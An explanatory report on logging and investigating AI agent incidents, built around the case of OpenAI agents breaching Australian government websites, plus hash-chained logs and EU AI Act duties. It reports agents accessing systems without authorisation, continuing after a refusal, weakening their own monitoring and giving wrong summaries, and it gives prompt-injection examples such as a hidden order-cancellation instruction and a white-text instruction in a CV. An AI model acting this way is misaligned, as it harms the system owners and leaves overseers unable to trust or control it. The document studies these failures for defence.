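OpenAI began this review after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI blamed poor monitoring and alarms for its failure to notice that intrusion at the time. The same weakness probably explains the Medicare delay. In *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026), OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected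 the activity and "paged our team for urgent human review". OpenAI could test this by running the June records through the current system.

Searching old records for such incidents is expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI was using about 7,000 GPUs to review around 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, or at least $15 million a month.

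OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company didn't contact Services Australia until 10 September, 29 days later. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said it had learned that it was better to inform people even with partial information. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for both the unauthorised access and its response.

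The need for more facts is a poor reason to delay a warning while the flaw is still open. Services Australia confirmed in September that the vulnerability existed, so for about four weeks OpenAI knew of a way into a government server that its operator apparently didn't know about. Evidence can also be lost during the delay. If a server deletes its logs after 60 days, entries from 19 June disappear on 18 August. The operator could have saved them after a warning on 12 August but not after one on 10 September.

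The government was also slow, though by days rather than months. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, in a mailbox for public reports of security flaws. Services Australia's security team found it almost 36 hours later in what the documents call a "daily sweep", although a sweep at the same time every day would have found it within 24 hours. After the weekend, the team confirmed the flaw on Tuesday 15 September and reported it to the national cyber security centre. The Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

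It's less clear why Services Australia hadn't noticed the intrusion on its own. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that it "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. The server may not have logged the agent's requests, it may have logged them without raising an alert, or the logs may have expired. The government and OpenAI haven't published enough to distinguish these explanations.

Their accounts of the breach also differ slightly. OpenAI mentioned one small test file in its email, while Albanese, citing Services Australia, said that the agent wrote "files" to an internal server. He may have been speaking loosely, or the server may have held something that OpenAI's review missed. Comparing the agent's commands with the server's records could show which is correct.

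The assessment of other websites also changed. On 24 September Marles said the agents' contact with three other government bodies appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. Five days later Smalley and Greig reported that the breaches had also affected two of them, the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales and Victoria's health department. By October, according to Information Age, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data within at least five Australian government websites. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had looked for similar cases involving its own agents and found none. As with any search that finds nothing, the reliability of this result depends on how complete the records are.

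Even less information is public about GTG-1002. Anthropic had the requests but recognised the campaign only after sustained activity, which suggests that alerting was slow. The start date and the dates of the notices are not public, so outsiders can't measure the delay or tell whether missing records contributed to it. Anthropic says it notified affected organisations during the investigation, so victims may not have had to wait the two months until publication to learn of the campaign.

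### What a record of an agent's actions needs

A journalist asked Albanese whether the AI had started this by itself or whether a state or someone else was behind it. The server's log could hardly answer that, because it would show only where the requests came from and what they contained. The answer requires records from inside OpenAI:

| Record | What it would show in the Medicare case |
|---|---|
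| User identity | the person or automated process that started the run |
| Agent identity | which of many agents sent the commands |
| Model version | whether it was the internal model without the usual safeguards |
| Instructions | whether anyone had asked for non-public data |
| Retrieved text | what the agent read before it changed its approach, including any injected instructions |
| Tool calls and results | each command sent and the server's reply |
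| Time | which entries in the server's log match |
| Linking identifier | which steps belong to the same run |

The results need to be the tool's actual replies, because an agent's summaries can be wrong, as Claude's were. The model version matters because a developer may replace a model within weeks, and investigators who repeat the task with a newer one may see different behaviour. A reasoning trace might explain why the agent kept going after a refusal, but developers often hide these traces from outsiders.

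The linking identifier is usually a long random number that the software creates when a task begins and attaches to every later step. Engineers already use this method to follow a request through many programs. The Trace Context web standard puts the identifier in a header sent with each request, so a second company can store the same number without learning anything about the user. Each log entry should also identify the step that caused it, since an agent may do several things at once.

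OpenAI could configure the network equipment that carries its agents' traffic to add the identifier, so that an agent couldn't leave it out. Services Australia could then have given the number to OpenAI, which could have used it to retrieve the run. This wouldn't work against GTG-1002, whose operators sent their attacks from systems they controlled and had no reason to identify themselves. In such cases, investigators have to match times, network addresses and exact commands across both sets of records. The clocks must also agree closely when an agent performs several operations a second.

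### How one missing link hides the cause

Suppose a wholesaler uses an AI agent to manage its orders. The agent runs on one company's platform, uses another company's model and reaches a warehouse through a third company's software. The warehouse then cancels an order that nobody at the wholesaler meant to cancel.

| Step | Time | Whose record | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9:00:00 | wholesaler | an employee asks the agent to update the delivery dates of open orders |
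| 2 | 9:00:04 | agent platform | the agent reads a supplier's web page with a hidden instruction to cancel order 118 |
| 3 | 9:00:09 | model developer | the model requests the tool call "cancel order 118" |
| 4 | 9:00:10 | connecting software | the software forwards the request from an account that all the wholesaler's agents share |
| 5 | 9:00:11 | warehouse | the warehouse cancels the order |

If all five entries share an identifier, the investigator can trace the cancellation back to the web page. The wholesaler can then block the page and check whether other agents have read it.

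Suppose the platform didn't record step 2, and the model developer, to protect its customers' privacy, stores only the requested action and not the text the model read. The other four records are still correct and linked, but they show only an employee making a harmless request and a model cancelling an order nine seconds later. The model may have misunderstood the employee, or something it read may have deceived it. The wholesaler can't tell whether to change the instructions, switch to another model or look for an attacker, who may since have removed the hidden sentence from the page.

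If the gap is at step 4, the warehouse can tell only that one of the wholesaler's agents cancelled the order, because they all share an account. If 50 agents were active that minute, the investigator would have to search the records of all 50.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of incidents into three kinds: the system itself, such as its training data; the context, such as a prompt injection; and the agent's cognition, such as a misunderstood request. It recommends that developers and the companies using agents keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the system's tools, and give investigators access on request. In the order example, the missing page would show whether the cause was contextual or cognitive.

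Even a complete record may not make the cause obvious. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected logs of failed tasks from 127 systems in which several AI agents worked together, then asked language models to find the agent and the step responsible. At best, the models identified the correct agent 53.5% of the time and the correct step only 14.2% of the time. Current models would probably do better, but a long log can contain many odd steps, most of which may have had no effect on the outcome.

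### Protecting the record from the agent

An agent that can edit its own log can remove the evidence of what it did, either because an attacker told it to or to get past an obstacle to its task. OpenAI reported in 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude tested stolen passwords on the victims' logging systems as well as their databases. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude changed any logs, but access to those systems could have allowed the attackers to do so.

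The first protection is to store the records where the agent can't reach them. The software that carries out the agent's tool calls, not the agent itself, should write each entry and send it to a separate system under a different account. That account should be able to add entries but not change or delete them. Aviv Nahum of the security company Above Security made the general point to Smalley and Greig that the thing you are trying to contain shouldn't be responsible for containing itself.

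Separate storage still leaves the administrators of that system, and anyone who steals their passwords. A hash chain makes their changes detectable. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length number, and even a small change to the text gives a completely different result. Each entry's hash also includes the previous one:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, entryᵢ is the new entry and hᵢ₋₁ is the hash before it. A much simplified function shows the effect. Let each entry be a number, start from 0, and calculate each hash by multiplying the previous one by 3, adding the entry and keeping the last two digits. Someone later changes the second entry from 40 to 41:

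| Original entry | Original hash | Altered entry | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 40 | 76 | 41 | 77 |
| 7 | 35 | 7 | 38 |
| 25 | 30 | 25 | 39 |

The change affects every later hash, so anyone who kept the original final hash of 30 can see that the log is different. Because these hashes have only two digits, a forger could easily find other entries that also produce a final hash of 30. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces 256-bit hashes, and no known method can find a matching forgery in a practical amount of time.

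The hash chain doesn't help if the intruder can rewrite the whole log, because the intruder can change an entry and recalculate all the later hashes so that the log looks consistent. The operator therefore has to send the latest hash regularly to someone the intruder doesn't control, such as an auditor or another company. If the operator does this every hour, an intruder can secretly rewrite at most the last hour of entries. The operator can also use the outside hash to detect whether someone has cut entries off the end, which isn't possible with the chain alone.

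The same method could help two organisations that don't fully trust each other. On 12 August, while it was still investigating, OpenAI could have sent Services Australia a short warning about the flaw and the hash of its records, which would have revealed nothing about OpenAI's model. When OpenAI later handed over the full records, the agency could have checked that nobody had changed them since.

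A hash chain can't show that an entry was true or complete when the software wrote it. The Copilot entries that lacked file names would have passed every check, because nobody had altered them.

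## The EU AI Act's duty to keep logs

OpenAI could reconstruct the Medicare breach because it had chosen to keep records of its agents' runs. The European Union's AI Act will make record-keeping compulsory for AI systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk if it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants, or if it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that falls under the product-safety laws listed in Annex I.

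*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment adopted in July 2026, postponed the start of the logging duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

### What companies must record and keep

Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer uses it for work. *Article 12*, as the European Commission publishes it, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial changes, or that help the provider and the deployer monitor the system.

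Article 19, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, requires providers to keep these logs, and the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the same of deployers. Each must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Logs kept for only six months would still have existed when OpenAI found the Medicare breach, within 54 days, but logs of Ding's first uploads would have been gone when Google found them after 587 days.

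The words "under its control" matter when a company rents a system and the vendor stores all the logs. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, warns that a system often outlasts the customer's contract, so relying on the vendor's logs alone is risky.

Article 12 gives a specific list of contents only for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watch list. These systems must record at least:

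- when each use started and ended
- which reference database the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- who checked the result

The third item doesn't cover adversarial attacks that prevent a match. If someone wears patterned glasses that stop the system from recognising them, the list doesn't require the operator to keep the image that would show the glasses. The general duty to record events relevant to risk might require it, but keeping the face of everyone who didn't match would create a huge database of people who had done nothing wrong.

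Article 15 separately requires providers to take appropriate measures against adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality, but it doesn't specify what to log about these attacks.

### Why the EU postponed the duty, and which systems escape it

The European Union said it delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards weren't ready and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

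The amendment also keeps an exemption for older systems. If a hiring system is already on the market before 2 December 2027, its provider doesn't have to add logging unless the provider significantly changes the design. The provider can also keep selling new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

Replacing the AI model inside a product could well count as a significant change, so products that providers update often may soon lose the exemption. A provider could also delay an update to keep the exemption, which would be bad for security if the newer model resisted attacks better.

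### Reporting serious incidents

Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, gives the definition, and the European Commission's *Article 73* gives the deadlines:

| What the incident caused | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
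| a person's death | 10 days |
| serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |
| a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 if the breach is widespread |

The reporting period starts when the provider or, in some cases, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can send a partial report first and the rest later. That option would have suited OpenAI, which says it delayed its warning about the Medicare breach to gather more facts.

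The provider must then investigate. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes. But Article 73 has no explicit rule on routine log deletion. If a provider learns of an incident just under six months after it happened, the most important entries may be only days from deletion, so it should suspend deletion as soon as it suspects an incident.

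According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the reporting duty has applied since 2 August 2026, but only to high-risk systems. The amendment postponed the article that defines those systems, so it's unclear whom the duty binds before December 2027. Article 55 separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

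### A hiring system and an office assistant

Suppose a company uses an AI system to rank job applications. On 1 March 2029 an applicant sends a CV with an instruction hidden in white text, and the system ranks that applicant first. The company discovers the trick on 1 November, eight months later. Another company uses a general office assistant to draft emails and summarise files, and it too discovers an attack after eight months. Assuming the hiring system is too new for the exemption, the Act treats the two companies very differently:

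| | Hiring system | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic recording of events | required | not required |
| Minimum storage | six months | none |
| Full text of each CV or question | not specified | not required |
| Entries from the day of the attack | possibly deleted | possibly never recorded |

National Law Review lists employment among the Annex III uses that the new deadline covers. Mondaq, which publishes law firms' articles, reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, so a hiring system would still be high-risk if a recruiter made the final decision.

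The company and its provider could both have deleted the entry on 1 September, two months before anyone looked for it. A rejected applicant could argue that six months is too short when people may challenge a system's decisions much later, but the Act gives no other figure.

The entry might not have helped much anyway. If it contained only the time, the application number and the score, the investigator could see that the applicant came first but not why. The hidden instruction would be in the text the model received, and Article 12 doesn't specify whether a hiring system has to store that text.

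One applicant cheating their way to an interview probably isn't a serious incident. If the hidden instruction had made the system reject every woman who applied, the company might have broken EU equality law, and the provider would then probably have to report the incident.

The logging articles normally do not cover an assistant for general office work, because a system's classification depends on its intended purpose. The flaw that kept file names out of Copilot's audit log would therefore probably not have violated these articles, even if they had already applied. Other laws, or a contract with the customer, might require a complete log.

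The boundary between high-risk and other systems isn't always clear. In May, the Commission published the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) to help companies classify their systems. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, providers of multi-purpose systems are expected under the guidelines to describe the possible uses.

A customer can also make a system high-risk by using it for a new purpose, for example if the personnel department starts ranking applicants with the office assistant. Secure Privacy, a vendor of privacy software, says that under Article 25 an organisation that repurposes a general system in this way becomes its provider. The customer would then be responsible for logging in a product it didn't build and may be unable to alter.

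### What the standards have to settle

Article 12 doesn't define which events are relevant, what each entry should contain or how to protect it from changes. The EU leaves much of this to technical standards. If a provider follows a standard that the EU has listed in its Official Journal for this purpose, the authorities presume that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers.

The main international standard will be ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. Its stated subject is common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems, and a model for organising the information. Providers are supposed to use it alongside a risk management system.

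Voting on an earlier draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970 (ISO/IEC, 2025), closed on 11 February 2026. By June the standard had reached the final draft, the last stage before publication, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). Its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was still at the stage where national standards bodies comment and vote. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) lists 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European version of the international standard. If it is published then, providers will have less than six months to apply it before the first deadline.

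Until then, engineers have to interpret Article 12 themselves. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* suggests logging each output with enough information to find the input that caused an unwanted result. It also suggests giving datasets unique identifiers, so that an investigator can tell which data the developer used to train the model.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that technical logs aren't enough when people and AI systems work together, because many failures come from unclear roles or weak oversight. In the hiring example, a log could show that a recruiter approved the ranking after four seconds, but not whether the recruiter knew they were supposed to check it. The argument is convincing, but a company that also recorded what its recruiters knew would have to monitor them much more closely.

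### Storage is cheap, but a full log is dangerous

A company could avoid many of these problems by keeping everything, and for ordinary text the storage would cost very little. A service that handles a million exchanges a day, at 10 kilobytes each, produces 10 gigabytes a day:

10 gigabytes × 183 days = 1,830 gigabytes, or about 1.8 terabytes

For a business with a million exchanges a day, storing six months of them costs about $37 a month, assuming about 10 kilobytes per exchange and a price of two cents per gigabyte per month. An AI agent that reads long documents might need a megabyte per exchange, which raises the cost to about $3,700 a month. Copies, searches and security cost extra, but a business with that many exchanges can usually afford them.

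Privacy is usually the greater problem. The log of a hiring system may contain applicants' addresses, health conditions and reasons for leaving their last job. The log of an office assistant may contain merger plans, passwords employees have pasted into questions, and passages from every confidential file the assistant has read. An intruder who finds the log doesn't have to break into each system the information came from.

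The longer a company keeps its log, the more an intruder can steal at once. In the calculation, the log holds 183 million exchanges after six months. If the company deleted entries after 30 days, the log would hold 30 million.

EU data protection law also applies to these logs, and it generally requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it. A company therefore can't use the AI Act alone to justify keeping every conversation forever.

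### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

A court can also force a company to keep logs it has promised to delete. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in a federal court in New York. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete. The publishers feared that people who had used ChatGPT to get around paywalls would delete the evidence.

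OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it. The order overrode this for consumer accounts and many API customers, most of whom were not involved in the dispute. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

OpenAI's general duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep what it had already saved under the order.

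In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats after removing details that identified the users. OpenAI objected because it wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant chats, but Stein rejected the objection in January 2026. The courts thought the users' privacy was adequately protected by the limited size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and an order restricting who could see the chats.

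The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order, so these users' chats were available to the court simply because OpenAI still had them. Even with names removed, someone who describes their job, town and illness in a chat may be recognisable.

### What an investigator loses when a company keeps less

One compromise is redaction, in which software removes personal details before it stores an entry. The software will miss some details, and it can also remove evidence. In the EchoLeak attack, the stolen data was part of an image's web address. If software had removed confidential text from the logged address, an investigator could not have seen what the attacker took.

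Replacing each name with a code preserves more information in the logs. An investigator can see, for example, that the same person appears in 40 entries, and someone with the key can identify that person. The company then has to protect the key as carefully as it would have protected the names.

A company can also delete the text after 30 days but keep the metadata, such as the user, time, model version and file names, for two years. At 500 bytes per exchange, two years of metadata from a million exchanges a day takes up only 365 gigabytes. In the hiring example, the investigator could still see when the system ranked the CV and which version of the model it used, but not the hidden instruction.

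Storing a hash of the CV would help if the personnel department still had the original file, because the investigator could hash that file and check that it was the one the system had received. The investigator couldn't recover the CV from the hash alone. Metadata can be sensitive too, since a file name such as "Redundancies in May" reveals a good deal by itself.

Restricting access preserves the most evidence. The company keeps the full text encrypted and requires two people to approve each search. Getting approval takes time, which matters during an attack, and analysts can't freely look through the text for patterns that no automatic rule covers. Encryption also doesn't protect the text from a court order, because the company can decrypt it.

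Most companies would probably do best to keep encrypted text for a few months, keep metadata for longer, and never delete entries connected with an alert. This approach would still fail in the hiring example if the company deleted the text before anyone noticed the attack.

### Incident deadlines in California and New York

Two American states set deadlines for reporting incidents, but their laws contain much less about logs. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours.

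A developer can't write a useful report in 72 hours unless it already has records of what happened. But neither law specifies how to record and store events in as much detail as the EU's logging articles do.

The definition of an incident also limits what these laws cover. In California, stealing a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a theft by a competitor that injured nobody wouldn't qualify. OpenAI's 29-day delay over the Medicare breach was longer than either deadline, but the breach probably wouldn't have qualified in California because nobody was hurt.

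California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer whose logs are too poor to reveal an incident may never have to report it.
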